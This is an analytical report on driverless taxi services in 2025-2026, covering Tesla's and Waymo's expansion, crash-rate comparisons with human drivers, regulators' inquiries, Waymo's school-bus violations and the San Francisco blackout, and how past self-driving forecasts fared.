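Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 22 June 2025. It used 10 to 12 of its Model Y family cars and invited the riders. An employee sat in the front passenger seat with a button that could stop the car. In July the company started a service around San Francisco with an employee in the driver's seat.

On 22 January 2026 Tesla began running some of the Austin cars with no employee aboard. It also said it would add seven cities in the first half of the year. By the end of June it had added Dallas and Houston. Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed in July, and Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. Tesla therefore reached seven new cities a little over four months late, a short delay compared with those in Musk's other forecasts.

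Tesla calls these rides "unsupervised", which leaves open whether anyone is responsible for the driving remotely. By November the service ran 24 hours a day and covered about 1,370 square miles across the eight areas, from 443 in Austin to 24 in Tampa. The San Francisco service still had drivers. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) attributes this to California law, but Waymo and Cruise both obtained driverless permits in the state.

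Cybercabs began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September and in Dallas on 19 November. Tesla's registered fleet in Texas grew from 42 vehicles in late May to 1,302 on 10 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). By the end of November, the state's register listed 1,107 Cybercabs alone. But registration only permits a car to operate, and riders had logged only 518 of these Cybercabs on the road, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026).

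| Date in 2026 | Tesla's cumulative miles with no employee aboard |
|---|---|
| Late July | 380,000 |
| 3 September | Over 1 million |
| 18 October | 3.1 million |

On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether this included miles with employees aboard. It probably did, because otherwise the fleet would have had to drive about 160,000 miles a day since late October, more than three times its pace in September and early October.

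In October Musk declared victory over Waymo after Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally.

### Crashes

The early record, with monitors aboard, was poor. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) counts 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to January 2026. How bad this looks depends on the comparison:

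| Human comparison | Miles per human crash | Tesla's rate relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate including unreported crashes | 200,000 | 3.5 times |
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions | 229,000 | 4 times |
| Police-reported crashes, per vehicle | 300,000 | 5 times |
| Police-reported crashes, national total | 500,000 | Nearly 9 times |

Fourteen crashes is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval runs from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Even the lower rate is about twice the human crash rate most favorable to Tesla. The monitors presumably prevented some crashes too. But robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers wouldn't. Fortune reported that Tesla withholds its descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell which were serious or who was at fault.

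Tesla's later figures, for cars with no employee aboard, look much better. At first the cars had driven too few miles to show anything. Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that the company announced that total in July. Even if there were no injuries, that is too few miles to show with 95% confidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, which Live in the Future calculated would take about 1.08 million injury-free miles. Average human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash.

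By 18 October the cars had driven 3.1 million miles, still without an injury. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. If so, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had only about one chance in 9,000 of having none. This is good evidence that the cars injure people less often than human drivers do, provided the human figure covers similar streets at similar speeds. Tesla produced that figure itself, and its robotaxis keep to slow city streets. The record is almost no evidence about collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, because Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had an average of just over 0.5 over the same distance. It is even weaker evidence about deaths, which are far rarer.

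AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts 43 robotaxi crash reports in federal filings, including those with monitors, and gives a median speed of one mile an hour. In one crash, another vehicle hit a Cybercab stopped in traffic. In another, a Cybercab carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge in a parking lot, crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the curb. Nobody was hurt.

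Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous blogger and critic of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that recent crashes rose faster than miles driven, and that five cases in which remote operators intervened cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4. The first claim is hard to check because Tesla's safety report leaves out miles driven with monitors, while the crash filings include them. The second depends on whether the operators advised the car or drove it.

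### The regulators' questions

NHTSA has two inquiries into the software in customers' cars. One concerns sun glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras' view. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect the problem or warn the driver until immediately before impact. The agency upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, in March 2026 and was still requesting data from Tesla in July. The inquiry is directly relevant to Tesla's decision not to use lidar. Tesla's robotaxis provide little evidence that cameras are enough in such conditions, because only 113,000 of their 3.1 million miles were in rain.

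NHTSA opened the other inquiry in October 2025, after dozens of reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. It covers 2.9 million vehicles, nearly every Tesla with the software. Ott reported that by December 2025 the agency was examining 62 complaints.

On 3 September 2026, the day public Cybercab rides began, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the car, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met federal safety standards. In October, the agency began reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026).

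### The forecasts that fall due in December 2026

Musk forecast millions of fully autonomous Teslas by the second half of 2026. Customers' cars still need a supervising driver, and Texas has about 1,800 registered robotaxis, so his forecast is too high by a factor of about a thousand.

Musk's January forecast of "dozens of major cities" has almost certainly failed too. Tesla operated in eight metropolitan areas in November, and it announced Cybercab rides for 10 December in Miami, where it already operates. The eight areas hold about a tenth of the US population, and the service covers only parts of them. Musk had made the forecast conditional on regulatory approval, but Tesla still covers only parts of Texas and Florida, even though both states impose few restrictions.

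In July 2025 Musk also said he was confident that owners would be able to add their own cars to the robotaxi fleet in 2026. In October 2026 Tesla moved the date to 2027. Something close to his forecast could still happen in 2026, because Tesla has invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus a $299 monthly subscription. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) gives December as the target for the first deliveries. If even a few arrive on time, private customers would own cars with no steering wheel, though only in Texas at first.

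### A bad forecaster, a late technology, or both

The case against Musk as a forecaster is strong. An unbiased forecaster who is uncertain should sometimes be too pessimistic, but nearly all of Musk's misses were too optimistic. He could have used his own record to correct for this. In 2015 he allowed three years for a goal that Tesla took more than ten years to reach in part of one city. In October 2024 he said that he tended "to be a little optimistic with time frames", but in the same answer he predicted unsupervised driving in Texas and California in 2025. It started in Texas a few weeks late and has not yet started in California.

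Musk also had little reason to correct himself. His forecasts helped sell FSD and supported Tesla's share price, and his pay package includes a target of a million robotaxis. When investors sued over his statements, a judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning optimism too vague to count as a promise.

The case for Tesla's approach is much stronger than it was in 2024. Its cars now carry the public in eight areas with nobody at the wheel, which many critics doubted was possible without lidar. Tesla can also build Cybercabs quickly in its own factory. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, while Tesla claims to have done so less than 18 months after its service opened. But this comparison counts Waymo's early research and leaves out Tesla's preceding decade of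 work on driver assistance.

Tesla has yet to show that one system can drive on all roads. It has expanded much as Waymo did, starting with employees aboard and opening one bounded area at a time. Musk expected the software to work everywhere as soon as it worked in one place, so his forecast for the number of autonomous Teslas was wrong by a factor of a thousand, even though driverless rides in Austin began just seven months later than he predicted.

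This limits what his record can show about AI forecasting in general. Most of his missed dates came from the same belief about how the technology would spread, held by one man with much to gain from it. They are closer to one mistake than to twenty, though critics sometimes count each as another failed prediction about AI.

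## Driverless taxis spread to more cities, 2025 and 2026

Tesla is still a small competitor to Waymo in the United States. In May 2024 Waymo was giving more than 50,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to The Star's *Waymo’s robotaxis make 50,000 trips per week in the US* (2024). By September 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 a week in 15 American cities, with about 4,000 cars.

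### Ten times as many rides

Waymo reached 500,000 weekly rides in March 2026, as Oh reported in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Weekly rides had risen tenfold in 22 months, at a fairly steady rate rather than exponentially. Waymo took three months to go from 50,000 to 100,000 (a figure Human Progress relayed from NBC News), eight more to reach 250,000, and another eleven to reach 500,000. In each period, it added between 17,000 and 23,000 weekly rides per month.

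The company has not announced a higher total since, and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* still gave the figure as 500,000 in December. The real number is probably somewhat higher, because FutureSearch, a forecasting site, puts the fleet's driving at 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter and 6 million by late November. In December 2025, Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Adding 23,000 weekly rides each month would have brought it to only about 700,000.

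Waymo's growth slowed in California, its largest market. The state's Public Utilities Commission collects exact trip counts, which are better evidence than a company's round numbers. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports that Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the state in the third quarter of 2026, 3% fewer than in the second. July and August were weak, perhaps because Waymo had stopped using freeways in May and returned to them only gradually from the end of July. Ridership reached a record of about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than the previous peak, in April.

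Waymo's cars also drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, 18% more than in the second. They had no passenger for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that Waymo may have been moving cars into new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left cars badly distributed. The trip data fit all three explanations. If the fleet has outgrown demand, then demand has begun to limit Waymo's growth in California, and better software alone would not speed up that growth much.

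About two-thirds of the cars are still in three cities. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown of a fleet of at least 3,800, with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Denver, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa had only dozens each. Herger's estimate of four million rides a month across all cities is too high. He assumes 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, but the state counted only 1.53 million in all of California in September.

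About 11.3 million people, or roughly 3% of Americans, lived in Waymo's service areas in October. Even for them, a Waymo can be slower than a human driver. KSAT's *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026) compared rides to the San Antonio airport that month. Waymo and Uber both charged about $24, but the Waymo took 31 minutes for a trip that usually takes 15 because it avoided the freeway.

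### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo employees first drive the cars by hand to map the streets of a new city, according to *Waymo’s robotaxi expansion accelerates with 3 new cities*. The software then drives with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) explains that engineers compare the software's driving with a proven baseline, look for anything specific to the city, and adjust the software if needed.

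Next, the cars drive with nobody at the wheel and carry only employees. Waymo then invites people from a waiting list, and later lets anyone with the app hail a car. It had carried nearly 150,000 invited riders in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston before opening to everyone in both cities in August 2026. Once a city is open to everyone, Waymo adds neighbourhoods, airports and, in some cities, freeways.

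The last stages have become much shorter:

| City | First driverless trips | Open to everyone | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | November 2017 | October 2020 | 35 |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | June 2024 | 27 |
| Miami | November 2025 | April 2026 | 5 |
| Dallas | Late 2025 | August 2026 | About 8 |
| Tampa | Summer 2026 | October 2026 | About 3 |

The earlier stages have become shorter too. Waymo (2023) announced its Austin service in August 2023, after a few months of testing there, but the public had to wait until March 2025 to ride. In Tampa, Waymo was about to start manually driving its cars in late November 2025, as O'Kane (2025) reported in *Waymo enters 3 more cities*. It carried its first public riders there on 1 September 2026, a little over nine months later.

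San Diego and Tampa got their first public rides on the same day, although SanDiegoVille (2025) reported that supervised tests had begun in San Diego in early 2025. California's Public Utilities Commission approved service in San Diego only in mid-August 2026, so permits probably account for some of San Diego's longer wait.

These times depend on Waymo's confidence as well as its software, because the company decides when a city is ready. Waymo also takes less risk by opening Tampa with a few dozen cars than it would with a thousand.

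### What made it faster

Newer sensors probably explain little of the expansion so far. *Waymo Production Autonomous Driving Deployment*, a set of third-party notes, credits Waymo's sixth-generation system with cheaper, longer-range lidar and radar that works better in rain and snow. But Waymo opened the Ojai, the van that carries this system, to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles only on 19 August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). By then the company had been giving 500,000 rides a week for months, mostly in Jaguars with older sensors. The new system may matter more from now on. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo designed it with snowier roads in mind and is sending Ojais to Denver, so this winter will test how well it handles snow.

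Simulation is harder to judge. Waymo has long simulated far more miles than it drives, so the recent change is in what its engineers can simulate. *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* describes a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google model that generates virtual scenes. Engineers can take a recorded drive and change the weather or the time of day, or put an elephant in the road. They can also feed in dashcam video and get the sensor data a Waymo car would have recorded there.

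This helps a company that did much of its early testing in sunny cities. Dashcam video also partly answers Koopman's objection that simulators test only hazards somebody has thought of, since other people's cameras have recorded many hazards that no engineer would imagine. Outsiders can't tell how many miles of road testing the simulator has replaced, or how well a car's performance in simulated rain predicts its performance in real rain.

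The third change is how Waymo trains its driving software. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that underlies the driving software, the simulator and a "critic" that grades the driving. Part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another part, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be clear, but the car should probably turn around. The full model is too big to run in a car, so engineers train a smaller one to imitate it. A separate program checks each path before the car follows it.

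When the critic finds poor driving in the fleet's records, Waymo generates a better response, trains the software on it and tests the result in simulation. Correcting a mistake in Austin can therefore, in principle, improve the driving in Tampa. Waymo claims the local peculiarities it must handle are "becoming fewer with every city". Its faster launches in new cities fit that claim, but they could also result from more money and more practice at setting up depots and training local fire crews. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 alone. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how much Waymo had to change its software for each new city.

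A shared model can spread faults as well as improvements. In November 2025 a Waymo executive told Fast Company (2025) that freeway driving should reach new cities faster than street driving, because freeways look similar across states. A year later Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city that had them, after California barred its driverless cars from freeways (Sega, *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*).

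Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI. He also said that rivals add risk by relying on a single neural network for the whole driving task. He has an interest in saying so, because Waymo's 15-year head start is worth much less if a newcomer can catch up by building a better model.

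### Zoox, China and trucks

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The company opened its service in Las Vegas in September 2025. It had only about 50 vehicles in service in January 2026, and it began charging for rides that August.

Baidu, the Chinese search company that promised commercial self-driving vehicles by 2018, reported that its Apollo Go service passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo reached that number six months earlier.

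Trucks are further behind. Aurora, which Chris Urmson now runs, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a human driver in spring 2025. By October it had reported 100,000 driverless miles, about what one long-haul driver covers in a year. An observer sat in the driver's seat for most of that distance at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Frey and Osborne had written in 2013 that truck driving would "soon" be automated.

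### Scoring the old promises

Waymo's 2018 plan was for 20,000 Jaguars, the first due to enter service in 2020, to provide a million rides a day. Waymo now provides half a million a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is 7% of that target. Its fleet is about a fifth of the planned size, and each car provides roughly 18 rides a day, compared with the 50 planned and about 30 at the end of 2024. Waymo has therefore added cars faster than rides since then. According to a headline in InsideEVs, it now plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which would require it to more than quadruple its fleet in about a year.

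If Waymo's rides kept doubling every eleven months, as they did up to March 2026, the company would reach a million rides a day about three and a half years after that date. If it instead kept adding 23,000 weekly rides each month, it would take more than 20 years.

Anthony Foxx and John Zimmer made nationwide forecasts, so Waymo's mileage should be compared with total American driving. In mid-2026, Waymo was driving about 50 million miles a quarter. Americans drive about 820 billion miles a quarter, so Waymo accounted for one mile in 16,000. Even if it doubled its mileage every year, it would need 14 years to match today's total.

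The delay is different for each of the four thresholds:

| Threshold | Promised for | Arrived | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration drive | No well-known deadline | 2009 to 2010 | None |
| Driverless operation in one place | 2017 to 2019 | October 2020, in Phoenix | 1 to 3 years |
| Paid driverless service in many cities | 2019 to 2021 | Five metropolitan areas by June 2025, about ten by March 2026 | 4 to 6 years for ten cities; fifty have not arrived |
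| A car that drives anywhere a person can | 2020, by Elon Musk | Not yet | 6 years so far |

These delays count the first company to reach each threshold, which was usually not the one that made the promise.

The forecasters of 2016 expected driverless taxis in many cities within five years. It took nearly ten years, about twice as long, for about ten cities to get a service. Their forecasts look much worse when judged by the amount of service. Most Lyft rides were supposed to be in self-driving cars by the end of 2021, but at that point Waymo was serving the public without a driver in one metropolitan area.

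The people who disagreed in 2016 and 2017 made better forecasts. Gill Pratt of Toyota was right that Level 4 cars would be running in specific locations within a decade, though he was too optimistic about how many manufacturers would have them. Urmson was right that places with good weather would come first. Of Waymo's 15 cities, only Denver regularly gets heavy snow, and Waymo opened there in September. Urmson also expected the first places to have easy roads, which San Francisco does not.

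## How reliable the driverless cars are now

Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than the average human driver on the same city streets. They still mishandle some situations that most people manage, such as a stopped school bus, and these mistakes rarely appear in crash statistics. Most of the good evidence concerns Waymo, because other American operators publish little or no mileage data.

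### Waymo's own comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, 89% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the cars' crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
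|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

That works out to about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020, and about three serious ones instead of 58. Seven crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with the 93 the benchmark predicts.

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of how far people drive. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo's cars use, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because a mile downtown is usually riskier than a mile in a suburb. The data on Waymo's own crashes come from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator.

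NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. The correction favours Waymo, but without it the benchmark would be 2.56 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo would still have 74% fewer. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

### The insurance institute's count

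The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison in July 2026 in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with the crash reports that all operators of Level 4 cars filed between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation switched off, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo.

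Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends on which crashes the researchers judged serious enough to count. If they had counted all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample, the rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. Counting only the 25 clear cases would have given a rate of 0.5. But for Waymo's rate to match the human one, about 203 crashes would have to belong in the count. That is more than three times as many as the researchers included, and they are unlikely to have been that far wrong.

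| City | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

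In San Francisco, the size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on which human drivers its cars are compared with, though Waymo has the lower injury crash rate in both comparisons here. Teoh and colleagues used drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars kept mostly to the dense city. Their human rate was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, or 1.87 after correcting for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71. Waymo's current injury crash rate there is 90% below its own benchmark, but would be 64% below the 1.87 figure.

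IIHS also relied on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. Its results are consistent with Waymo's studies, which found especially large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but a crash rate can't be calculated from the mix of types alone.

None of this can be extended to driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers there. Cruise's crash rate was significantly higher than the human drivers' rate. Waymo's was lower, although Waymo had driven only about a million miles.

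### Why deaths remain unsettled

IIHS found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in those 50 million miles. Human drivers in the comparison had a fatal crash about every 45 million miles, so they would have had a one-in-three chance of covering the same distance without one.

At that rate, average drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo does not publish deaths separately from serious injuries, but it has had only about three crashes in the combined category. At most about three were therefore fatal, unless there are others among the crashes whose police reports Waymo has not yet obtained. Average drivers would have about a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes over the same distance. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. The 275 million miles in the RAND calculation would be enough only for a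 fleet with no deaths.

Waymo also cites its reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but such a simulation can include only the kinds of crash that human drivers have had, and driverless cars may cause new kinds.

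### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026), a site that campaigns for safer streets, says the average human driver is far too low a standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate below that average doesn't make a service "safe".

Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Removing drunk drivers from the comparison probably wouldn't close the gap. Drunk drivers are involved in 30% of road deaths, and if human injury crashes fell by that share, Waymo would still have about 75% fewer. Waymo also cites its insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered 25 million miles and found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Newer vehicles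 therefore cannot explain most of the difference either.

Many of Waymo's cars are empty, which must lower the injury rate somewhat because there are fewer people in them to hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS count, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. But Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and its airbag crashes are also 82% below the benchmark.

Slow streets may also explain some of the advantage. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The researchers could not correct for this because they had no mileage by speed limit. For the same reason, their finding that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human ones, is not strong evidence of a weakness, though some news reports treated it as one. Robotaxis may do more of their driving at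 night.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the broader criticism that regulators collect crash reports to monitor companies, and that these reports support comparisons of risk only with added assumptions. Both comparisons rely on such assumptions, but the assumptions differ, and both find a large advantage for Waymo. Continued checking will become harder as fleets grow. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* quotes Teoh as saying that the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

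### Most of the remaining crashes start with someone else

The Waymo car was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that it was probably the main cause of five crashes, and possibly of another five. Mistakes by Waymo cars therefore led to a crash serious enough to report to the police about once every five million miles.

Rear-end collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and they have fallen less than other types, by 48%. In the two-vehicle cases that IIHS counted, another driver ran into the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo ran into another vehicle twice. Better software can prevent only some of these crashes, for instance by braking less abruptly. This may be why the overall reduction in injury crashes has stopped improving. Waymo reported an 82% reduction at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same figure at 220 million.

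### How often the cars need help

Waymo's cars need help far more often than they crash. In California in the third quarter of 2026, remote staff helped at 161,824 stops, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, according to Hubbard. That is more than 7,000 such stops for each injury crash, based on Waymo's overall injury-crash rate. Waymo's cars have about 6.2 nines of reliability per mile if a failure means an injury crash, but only 2.3 if it means a stop that needs help.

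The rate of stops was the same in the second quarter, so there is no sign yet that the cars need less help. The rate is much lower than Cruise's in 2023, when its cars contacted staff every four to five miles. But Cruise counted every contact, while California's figure covers stops, so it may omit questions that staff answer while the car is moving.

Most of this help is for situations in which the car can wait, not for preventing crashes. If a car cannot tell whether it may pass a parked van and nobody answers, it blocks a lane. A crash develops in a second or two, before a person at a desk could understand the scene. There are also too few assistants to watch every car. Human Progress reports that in February 2026 Waymo had about 70 on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

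When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, the software did all the braking and a remote assistant helped only afterward. The child was on her way to school and had run into the street from behind a double-parked vehicle. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her. She had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the assistant then called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the curb.

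Waymo's model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. That prediction is about how the driver would have reacted, but NHTSA is also examining how the car should behave around schools at drop-off time. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a double-parked car might already have been going more slowly.

### Stopped school buses

Waymo has made a lot of progress in preventing rare hazards from injuring people within its operating domain. But its cars still stop in bad places or break the law in some unusual situations, most persistently around school buses.

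A driver may normally go around a bus that has stopped at the side of the road, but when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, traffic must stop and wait because children may be crossing. This exception makes school buses difficult for driverless cars, even though Waymo says its cars meet them thousands of times a week.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that officials in Austin counted at least 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and December. Waymo finished installing corrected software on 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. By late January, Austin had recorded at least four more violations since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB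 opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

In one of the January cases the software did detect that the car might have to wait. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB found that the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody was hurt. The car's violation resulted from the assistant's wrong answer, so correcting the driving software alone would not prevent this kind of mistake.

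Another violation followed in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. The update may still have helped, because NHTSA has not published the total, and a growing fleet meets more buses. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

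Waymo also said in January that its record around school buses was "superior to human drivers", and noted that Austin used to record more than 10,000 human violations a year. The numbers give that claim little support. People drive about 9.4 billion miles a year on surface streets in the Austin urban area, by IIHS's figures, so 10,000 violations is roughly one per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 21 million miles there up to June 2026 would have produced about 22 violations, and CBS News counted at least two dozen by January. The true human rate is higher, because the school district covers only part of the urban area, so Waymo may have been no worse than other drivers, but it does not seem to have been much better.

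### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and this mostly worked for the first few hours. In some cases, though, the car also sends a request to a remote assistant and waits for confirmation before going.

Around 5 p.m. these requests far exceeded their usual number and the assistants fell behind. Cars sat at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. In a filing with California's regulators, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, unable to proceed without help. Not all of these stops were at dark signals. The cars resumed driving themselves after more than 96% of the stops.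 Staff had to collect the cars that did not, and emergency workers moved two cars by hand.

One dark traffic light is an ordinary fault, but it was unusual for hundreds of cars to meet dark lights on the same afternoon. Asking for confirmation is a precaution that works for one car, but it jammed the whole system when so many cars did it. Miles driven one car at a time would not have exposed this problem, because each car handled its first dark signals well enough.

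Waymo added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff can act sooner. It can also now tell the cars which areas have lost power, so they send fewer requests. Both changes address the actual cause, but only for power cuts, and a flood or a failed mobile network could produce a different surge.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo paused freeway driving from May to July 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. TechSpot reported that the company was recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis over the problem, in an article linked from its *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

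Roadworks are common, but each site has its own arrangement of cones, signs and closed lanes, any of which can contradict the car's map. Failures are also harder to make safe on a freeway than on a city street, where the car can stop and call for help. On a freeway the car is moving much faster, and stopping in a live lane is a serious hazard. For two months Waymo responded by shrinking the operating domain, which immediately protected passengers and other drivers but made the cars less useful.

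Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so its 82% and 95% reductions provide no evidence about freeway driving. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. It has had trouble collecting more because it suspended freeway rides again late in 2026.

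## How scored forecasts did: surveys, bets and scorecards

Forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive have "tended to be overly optimistic", according to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). People who repeat this judgement are usually thinking of company promises and Musk's yearly dates, which became famous partly because they were bold. Bets, surveys and scorecards are a fairer test of experts as a group, because the forecasters stated in advance a date and how the forecast would be judged, and they weren't selected for making good headlines.

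### Ten cities by July 2023

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone disagreed with him, so he made about a dozen similar bets. In April 2016 he put the chance at 60%. He lost. In a retrospective on LessWrong, Christiano (2023) named Phoenix as the first city that might have qualified, and expected it to take at least two more years to reach ten cities.

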